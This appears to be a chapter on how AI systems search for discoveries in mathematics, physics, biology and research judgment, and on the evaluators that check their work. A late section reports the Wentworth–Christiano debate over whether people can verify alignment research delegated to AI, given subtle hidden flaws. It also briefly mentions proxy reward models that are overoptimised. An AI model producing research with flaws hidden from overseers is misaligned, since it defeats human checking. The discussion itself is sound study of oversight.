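*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used Lean for everything an evaluator can do. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaProof treats its task as a game. The position is Lean's list of what remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic. A tactic is one step of a proof, like the `obtain` lines above. Lean either rejects the move or returns a new list, and AlphaProof wins when the list is empty.

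AlphaProof also searches as AlphaTensor does, with a neural network that suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean guides the search by checking whether each tactic is legal and showing what is left to prove. But Lean doesn't measure whether a tactic has brought the proof closer to completion, so the search relies on the network's estimate for that.

Lean also provided the training signal, since the system learned from each proof that Lean accepted. This training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements.

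Some of the translations were bound to be wrong, but that does little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt correctly whatever the original problem meant. The team could therefore use a cheap, unreliable translator without making the evaluator unreliable.

People hand-translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal, one point short of gold. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the question and trained on those while trying to solve it. It took up to three days, whereas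 the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Newer systems use simpler designs to guide their search with a proof checker's feedback. *Aria*, described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), has one language-model agent write a whole proof and submit it to Coq, another proof checker. If Coq rejects the proof, a second agent keeps revising it, using the error message and the unproved goal. In about 16 days, with no human help, *Aria* proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs.

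### Gold medals in plain English

In 2025 two systems beat AlphaProof's score without using Lean. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six olympiad problems within the students' time limits and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the olympiad certified. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, OpenAI's model used no tools and was not trained mainly for the olympiad.

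This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the 2025 models were newer and the problems were different. Still, it rules out the simplest form of the reply to AlphaFold, that a system needs an outside evaluator while it works, because the human graders checked only the finished work. According to the same post, the model seemed to check its own thoughts much more precisely than earlier models did, perhaps because of a better algorithm or more frequent rewards in training.

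### Aletheia and First Proof

Olympiad problems have short solutions and belong to familiar types. First Proof, in February 2026, was a harder test. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own research whose proofs they had not published.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved six problems, and an OpenAI model solved about five. The organisers enforced no rules and did no grading in this round, so both counts depend on expert reviews done outside the project. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that Aletheia pairs a proof generator with an evaluator that reads the proofs in natural language and sends flaws back for revision. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that Aletheia can search the web and use computational tools.

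Aletheia does have an evaluator, but it is a language model rather than a tool people built for mathematics. That weakens the claim that people have to supply the score. It also raises the question of how good such an evaluator is. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's proofs for one First Proof problem. One was valid, and the other contained a fatal error so well hidden that GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating a precise objection to it.

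*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports error rates for OSVerify, its two-model method of screening proofs. The researchers ran it without Lean or the known solutions and set it to discard no more than 5% of valid proofs. After training, it caught about 90% of the invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, but only 62% of those to First Proof problems. If one in ten First Proof attempts were valid, only about 22% of those that passed would be correct. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability, so a stronger evaluator would do better.

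Even an unreliable evaluator can help guide a search. Liu, who helped build several such systems, describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro alone wrote a wrong proof. Rethlas, which runs GPT-5.5 in a loop with a natural-language evaluator, produced a correct proof in 44 minutes. Liu selected the example, so it doesn't show how often the loop helps.

### Physics calculations without a score

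*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run code, got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. It received no score as it worked. The physicists had chosen calculations with numerical answers that were hard to guess, and they graded only the final answers.

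One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a four-dimensional setting. The solver has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. This took one of that paper's authors about a day. An agent that can run code can catch some of its own mistakes, for instance by solving the equations twice with different settings, so some checking is possible even without an outside score.

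*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the agent had earlier scored nearly 90%, but several answers that the physicists had marked wrong turned out to be right, and the mistakes were in the human solutions. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes a wider audit in which physicists regraded leading benchmarks and found that faulty evaluations had made the models look much worse than they were.

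Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to extend a known result. They had to exclude anything without a definite answer, and they point out that physicists reach this kind of calculation only after building a theory and choosing a question to answer with it. TheoPhysEval therefore shows that Astra can solve problems without an evaluator when someone could easily have written one, and these are the problems on which training can reward success.

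### When the checking happened

Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture is that such focusing can't last, so it is much milder at a typical moment. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, written for the Chinese site DoNews, that OpenAI had a proof on 18 October 2026 and finished the Lean version the next day. The proof's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation.

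These dates suggest that Lean was a final check. If it had guided the search step by step, as it did in AlphaProof, the proof would have been written in Lean from the start and needed no translation. The dates don't rule out that the model tested individual lemmas in Lean along the way.

OpenAI released ten results in August. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare manuscripts, and it formalized each argument in Lean only after that. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for an existing model. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two public models then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then it was known that AI could solve the problem, which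 is itself a useful hint.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians did the final check.

The largest release had the least checking. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and they estimate that computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen. OSVerify found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints it reviewed, though a mistake in a paper does not necessarily invalidate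 its main result.

If 95% of the 372 results hold up, about 19 of more than 3,600 failures passed as successes, or roughly one in 200. Lean can't have done all the sorting of successes from failures. The model's own judgement is the most likely explanation for the rest, but nobody will know how accurate it was until people have checked the remaining proofs.

Sometimes the Lean proof comes before a version people can read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved the problem with a proof in Lean, which a mathematician then had to rewrite for human readers. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. That format doesn't show whether Lean guided the search, but hardly anyone could have confirmed a proof of that length without Lean.

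Translation into Lean is also a search, in which a model writes a passage, reads the error messages and tries again. If the error is in the mathematics itself, the model also has to repair the proof. A checker can therefore improve a result even when it is used only after the discovery. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

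### Dispensable, or already used up in training?

On one reading of this record, evaluators are dispensable. AlphaProof needed Lean because its network was weak at mathematics, and a model that reasons well enough can tell a good argument from a bad one by itself, as a mathematician does. On this view, the history of AlphaFold and FunSearch reflects the limits of early systems and is weak evidence about later ones.

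The other reading is that the evaluator shaped the model before anyone posed the problem. A model trained on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers may have learned the evaluator's standards, much as AlphaFold learned from half a century of measured structures. Ordinary mathematical text may have helped in the same way, because referees and readers have already filtered much of it. Astra still scored 92% on TheoPhysEval without web access, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have effectively memorized much of the literature.

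Knowing how the companies trained these models would help decide between the two, but they have published little about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without describing the tasks or the rewards. OpenAI's statement that it did not train the unit-distance model specifically for mathematics does not specify how many mathematical problems the model's general training included. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained Gemini Deep Think with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and given it a collection of good solutions.

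The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more about its training methods. It trained its R1 model (2025) partly by rewarding it for correct final answers in mathematics and for programs that passed tests. For DeepSeekMath-V2, later that year, it trained an evaluator on proofs that human experts had graded, then used the evaluator's scores to train a generator that writes proofs in ordinary language. That system also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. Its training signal came originally from human graders rather than a formal checker.

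So the published methods favour the training explanation, at least for the systems whose makers have described them. They don't prove it for the strongest models, and they can't show that a model would have failed without training on checkable problems. Showing that would require comparing two similar models, one trained on such problems and one not, and no company has published such a comparison at the scale of a leading model.

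OSVerify provides a small test of how well trained judgement transfers to new problems. Its researchers used reference answers to label proposed errors as serious or not, then trained the model that judges errors on those labels. When at most 5% of valid proofs could be discarded, training raised the share of invalid Putnam solutions that OSVerify caught from 70% to 90%. On First Proof problems, which were not in the training data, the share rose only from 58% to 62%, and on a third set it fell slightly. Training on checkable examples therefore helped with research mathematics, but much less than with Putnam problems. Transfer should be easier in mathematics than in drug development, because a reader can judge a proof from the text alone but cannot tell from reading whether a new drug works.

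## Research where the test exists but is slow and costly

Much of biology, medicine and chemistry depends on evaluators such as animal studies and clinical trials, which take weeks, months or years to give a result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a system can score huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is expensive and gives only part of the answer.

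Information theory can measure how much of the answer a test gives. A yes-or-no experiment yields at most one bit, and it yields that much only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If a molecule has a 5% chance of working, testing it yields about 0.29 bits on average, because researchers usually get the "no" they expected. If a test gives the wrong result one time in ten, it yields only 0.53 bits even when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

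Finding the one good candidate among 131,072, the number of routes through the maze, takes 17 bits of information. A laboratory that tested one candidate a week would need about 1,260 years on average. With week-long experiments that each ruled out half of the remaining candidates, it would need 17 weeks. Real experiments rarely divide the candidates so cleanly, but one result can still be evidence for or against many of them if researchers have a model of how they resemble one another.

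### Learning a stand-in for the test

Researchers usually train a model on a few dozen to a few thousand real experiments and use it as a cheap stand-in for the test. The model predicts the result for each untested candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and a formula uses both to choose the next experiment. Researchers call this active learning when the aim is to make the model more accurate, and Bayesian optimisation when the aim is to find the best candidate.

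Suppose a chemist wants to maximise a reaction's yield, and each trial takes a day. One round of Bayesian optimisation goes as follows.

1. The chemist starts from the trials done so far, under varied conditions. The best of them yielded 60%.
2. A computer fits a statistical model to the results. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar yields, so its predictions are confident close to past trials and uncertain far from them. For each untried set of conditions, it gives a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
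3. A formula turns each bell curve into a score. A common choice is the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, $b$, if trials that fall short count as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}=(\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}.$$

4. The chemist runs the trial with the highest score.
5. The result joins the data, and the next round begins.

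In the formula, $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The table gives the formula's results for three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Predicted yield | Expected improvement | After B yields only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% ± 2 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| B | 55% ± 15 | 3.8 points | already tested |
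| C | 52% ± 15 | 2.8 points | 0.04 points |

A has an 84% chance of beating the record, but only by a little, so the formula selects B, which has a 37% chance but could beat it by a lot. Suppose that B then yields only 40%, and that C's conditions are similar enough to B's that their yields have a correlation of 0.8. The model lowers its prediction for C from 52% to 40%, and its uncertainty from 15 points to 9. This nearly rules out C as well, so the chemist tries A next.

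A stand-in is a proxy, so a search for high scores will tend to find candidates that the stand-in overrates. Here the chemist tests those candidates, and the results correct the model where its scores were too high. A proxy that nobody updates, like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, doesn't get these corrections.

Yudkowsky counted designing an experiment as planning, and this formula does select an action by its predicted consequences. But it takes only one line of algebra because it covers only the next experiment and people supply the list of options, the quantity to maximise and the means of measuring it.

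### Halicin

Halicin is the best-known early success of a learned stand-in. In 2020 an MIT team that included the bioengineer James Collins reported that the molecule, which other researchers had studied and dropped as a diabetes drug, was a powerful antibiotic.

The team tested whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and about 5% did. They trained a neural network to predict this result from a molecule's structure, then used the network to rank a library of existing drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 molecules it ranked highest, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing in the laboratory. Of the 63 it ranked lowest, only two did.

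Halicin was one of the 51. It killed the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and treated two kinds of dangerous infection in mice. It is chemically unlike earlier antibiotics because the researchers had looked for molecules with that property. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* explains that this raised the chance of finding one that works in a new way. Halicin appears to kill bacteria by disrupting the electrical and chemical gradient across their membranes, and it may be hard for bacteria to evolve resistance to this.

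The team then used the network to screen more than 107 million molecules from an online catalogue in three days. Testing them all in the laboratory would have taken 29 years, even at 10,000 a day. The team tested 23 of them, chosen for their scores, unfamiliar structures and availability, and eight were active. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, two of the eight were potent against a broad range of bacteria and overcame common forms of resistance.

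The network only maps a structure to a number, so a slow evaluator doesn't by itself make an agent necessary. But the method needs a few thousand real results for training. The MIT team could collect that many because bacteria grow overnight and one plastic plate holds hundreds of samples.

Later projects repeated the method on harder targets. In 2023 researchers at MIT and McMaster University trained a network on about 7,500 molecules tested against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital bacterium that resists many drugs. They tested 240 of its suggestions and found nine antibiotics, including abaucin, which acts mainly on that species. In 2025 Collins's group used AI to design new molecules instead of searching a catalogue. The group made 24, and seven were active. Finding candidates has become much faster, but proving that one is a safe and effective medicine has not, and halicin is still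 an experimental drug.

### What agents add

A network like the one that found halicin needs suitable measurements to train on, and for many diseases there are none. Agents built on language models can draw on the published literature instead. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, for example, uses sub-agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The ranking acts as a learned evaluator that guides the search, and a laboratory does the final check on the few highest-ranked ideas.

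Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. In Google DeepMind's account, Peltz picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted liver cell regrowth.

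Two successes out of three is an excellent rate, but five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five work, picking three at random would include both 30% of the time. The drugs were also tested in cells, which are a proxy for patients. The result is a reason to test those two drugs further, but it is weak evidence that the agent has better judgement than the expert.

Robin, a system from the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse, also uses the results of each experiment to propose the next one, after one of its agents has analysed them. This is the same cycle as the chemist's, except that Robin doesn't need a fixed list of options. It can suggest a different kind of measurement, such as checking which genes a drug switches on. Robin found a possible drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that often leads to blindness.

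Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist and Robin each did in hours the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would typically take a research team weeks or months. The experiments are no faster, because cells grow at the same rate whether a person or an agent chose the drug.

### A hypothesis that was partly in print

The most famous story about Co-Scientist involves a question that a laboratory had already answered. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance get into different species of bacteria. They found that the DNA acquires tails from viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. In 2024, before the team had published the finding, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations,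 and the top one matched the team's own. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

The answer was less hidden than this suggests. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Google had given Co-Scientist a 2023 paper by the same team describing how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers then thought the DNA could only use tails from viruses in the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer were already in print, though in different places.

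Co-Scientist therefore started with the central idea, and its contribution was to extend that idea across species. This is still useful, since the team had taken years to do the same. But one success on a question with a known answer doesn't show how often Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis is right. And if the team had received the hypothesis at the start, it would still have needed experiments to confirm it, though it could have skipped the ones that tested wrong ideas.

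### Anthropic's search for enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a more ambitious test of what agents can do in biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and the lab's first result, an enzyme system that Anthropic compared to CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

The technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives the full account of a search run by Claude. The researchers asked it to look through a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent planned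 and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with these enzymes, and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

An agent made the featured discovery during a detour. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern belongs to a family of enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

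Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary software would have missed this. It sorts sequences by features that people choose in advance, so it overlooks oddities they didn't anticipate. A person might notice one while reading the sequences, but nobody can read billions of them. On this account, the agents contributed by noticing something for which no score existed. This is better evidence than the liver study provides that agents can do part of a scientist's job that a fixed evaluator can't guide.

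Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the row of repeats produces distinct short RNA molecules. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus therefore uses the repeats for something, or at least uses resources to make RNA from them. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, and don't know what the system does. People also directed more of the work than the announcement might suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report describes a second phase, after the initial search, in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

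Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. So far, the agents have succeeded at the first part, which is also quicker to check. Anyone can confirm the repeats by looking at the sequence, whereas finding their function takes experiments on living bacteria and viruses.

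Priority for the finding is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and he wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts, and no public evidence settles the matter. If the team did find the pattern first, the pattern is more likely to be important, but the search is weaker evidence that agents can find what experts have missed.

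### More ideas than tests

If AI speeds up the search for ideas but not the experiments, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu and colleagues looked for signs of this in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

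Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

These figures fit the idea that testing is now the bottleneck, though they don't measure it directly. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A longer backlog could also consist mostly of poor ideas, and clearing it would then produce few discoveries. A better way of deciding which hypotheses to test would help most, and the agents' rankings are an attempt to provide one.

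The wait can be long in drug development. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In an early trial, which Xu and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose on average in the highest-dose group, which had only 18 patients, and fell slightly in the placebo group.

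A larger trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real. Insilico announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that the first patient in this trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The trial tests only one molecule, and its result will come too late to guide the design of drugs that companies are working on now.

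### Can robots make the test cheaper?

Automated laboratories could speed up the test itself, an idea older than language models. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the laboratory robots Adam and Eve were already testing substances in yeast cells in 2008, evaluating the results and selecting what to try next.

Modern versions work well when the experiment is short and the result is a number. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves enzymes with almost no human help. AI models propose changes to an enzyme, robots make and test the altered versions, and the results train a model that proposes the next batch. In four rounds over four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants, the system made one enzyme about 26 times as active at neutral pH. It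 needs only the enzyme's sequence and a quantifiable measure of how good a variant is, which a person still has to choose even though robots make the measurement faster.

Robots can save only the time people spend handling samples and recording results. Suppose a round of experiments takes ten days, including seven for the cells to grow. Even if robots did everything else instantly, the round would still take seven days, so the laboratory could do only 43% more rounds a year.

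Robots can also run thousands of samples side by side. This helps greatly with a broad first screen, like the one that led to halicin, but less when each experiment must be chosen based on the result of the last. If a mouse study takes three months, a laboratory can complete four rounds a year, whether it tests ten molecules in each round or a thousand.

Experiments on living animals are also much harder to automate than chemistry. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments robots can handle are still fairly limited and mostly in chemistry. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, says that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Governments are starting to share the cost. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, has committed $100 million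 to a national network of automated laboratories. Robots can also produce results faster than their software can interpret them correctly, as the A-Lab's disputed crystals illustrate.

When a test is slow because the biology is slow, the only way to get a faster answer is to measure something else, such as the response of cells in a dish or an early change in a patient's blood. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such substitutes in a set of research tasks for AI agents. In one task, an agent designs the outer shells of viruses that could carry gene therapies. Part of the score depends on the designs' measured performance in past experiments, which stands in for any eventual benefit to patients. Another part depends on how the agent investigated, for example whether it considered rival explanations and backed its claims with evidence.

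Both kinds of score are available immediately, but both are proxies. A shell that performs well in the laboratory may fail in the body, and a careful investigation can still reach the wrong conclusion. Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery implies that a faster test is useful only if its results still agree closely enough with what happens in patients. Researchers have to run some of the slow trials to measure that agreement.

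## Research whose worth is a matter of judgment

Some research questions have no agreed test, not even a slow one like a clinical trial. Suppose an AI safety researcher has four months of funding and two project ideas. The researcher can carry out only one and will never learn what the other would have led to, and colleagues may disagree about whether the results were worth having. An argument that some future AI system will be safe is just as hard to test, because it depends on forecasts about a system nobody has built.

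### Concepts that change the standard

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Yuan Cao and Haiqian Yang describe an especially hard version of this problem, which they call the "verifier gap", in the invention of concepts such as number, entropy or gene. A new concept can change which questions people ask and what they accept as an answer, so its value may show only under standards that the concept itself helped to create. Negative numbers, for example, are useless for counting sheep but valuable for solving equations such as $x+5=3$, and only someone who already accepts negative numbers will agree that this equation has a solution.

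Cao and Yang make part of the idea precise. Let $F$ be a family of problems, and let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to problem $f$ that a searcher can find on a fixed budget using existing concepts. Let $L'(f)$ be the same length once a new concept $\pi$ is available, and let $L(\pi)$ be the length of the concept's definition. The concept pays for itself if

$$L(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L'(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L(f).$$

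They also require the concept to bring within reach some problems that the searcher couldn't solve on that budget before.

Suppose a definition takes 50 lines and saves ten lines on every problem it applies to. If researchers know of only three such problems, the definition adds 20 more lines than it saves, and an evaluator that counts only known problems will reject it. If they eventually find a hundred, it saves a net 950 lines. The total is easy to calculate, but researchers have to decide whether to keep the definition before they know all the problems it applies to, and they may need the definition to state some of the problems they haven't found yet.

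Human evaluators also get such cases wrong. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recount how Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, which the theory of the time ruled out for crystals. Many of his colleagues dismissed the finding because it contradicted that theory, and other scientists were hostile to it for years. Crystallographers later changed their definition of a crystal, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern too, because it contradicted the training data.

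The gap may be narrower than these examples suggest. In the 1948 paper that introduced his theory of information, Claude Shannon also used the new concept to work out how much data a noisy channel can carry, which already mattered to telephone engineers. Cao and Yang claim only that existing standards can't reveal a concept's full value. If those standards reveal enough to choose between concepts, an automated search for concepts could still work. DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, does this on a small scale. It solves a set of tasks, turns recurring code fragments into reusable functions, and uses those functions to solve later tasks. But people supply both the tasks and the test of success.

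Cao and Yang suggest keeping many apparently useless concepts alive until a use turns up, as happens in science when researchers follow their own curiosity. FunSearch's islands similarly preserve variety among programs, although every island uses the same score.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Most research doesn't introduce a new concept, but it can still be hard to judge. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have disagreed about how hard. The answer affects whether people could safely hand alignment research over to AI. If checking work is generally easier than producing it, people can delegate research they couldn't do themselves and reject whatever is bad.

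Wentworth thinks this often fails, and his evidence includes ordinary household goods. A person who doesn't know what to look for can buy a desk, a chair and a screen, see nothing wrong with them, and later get a sore neck from holding their head at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects research delegated to AI to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

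Christiano's example is computer security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out. People could therefore have one AI look for flaws in another's work, and would only have to judge the flaws it reported. If the work is too obscure to judge, they can ask for a clearer version.

However, confirming one flaw after another doesn't establish that none are left. Wentworth also argues that people would rarely find out about flaws too subtle for them to recognise even when a critic explains them. The shortage of known examples is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

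Christiano accepts that some things are harder to check than to make, but doubts that this matters much for delegation. Wentworth's argument needs only one property to be hard to check, if people's survival depends on it. Their remaining disagreement is over how often a good critic can reduce a question of judgement to a question of fact. Critics can often do this in mathematics, but mathematicians largely agree on what an error is. For example, some systems that screen proofs in ordinary language use one model to find possible errors and another to judge them.

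### Experts as the evaluator

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute for an agreed test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can predict that opinion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects in groups of three, with each group addressing one question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

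At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared the preference only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise this figure overall. Agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

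Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A critic can settle disagreements like these by pointing to the facts, as Christiano would expect. But pointing to a passage in the proposal can't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

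For the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. A more common measure, which counts only pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

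The bell-curve model of best-of-$N$ selection gives a rough idea of what this difference is worth. If an evaluator's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, it puts two random candidates in the right order with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. The model would therefore do about as well choosing from 100 proposals as an expert would choosing from four. This calculation assumes the experts' labels are correct. It also overstates how well both evaluators would do, because Baig and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with a clear difference.

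Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its score on the full benchmark also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

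The human standard is also weak. The schedule allowed each researcher about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The tastes of ten researchers may also differ from those of the wider field.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the exact ranking of models means little. But an earlier version of Astra had already solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics. If skill at checkable problems carried over easily to judging research ideas, these models should have done much better.

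### Citations, communities and personal taste

Other benchmarks do not require a panel of experts to judge every proposal. *TastyBench*, from 2025, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict the ranking. Citation counts are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are higher for fashionable topics and become available only after other researchers have read the work.

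*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what a whole research community chose to do. It measures how closely more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models in four areas of AI research, matched human papers from 2026. The benchmark was how closely the human papers matched one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level in the work they cited and 18% in their ideas.

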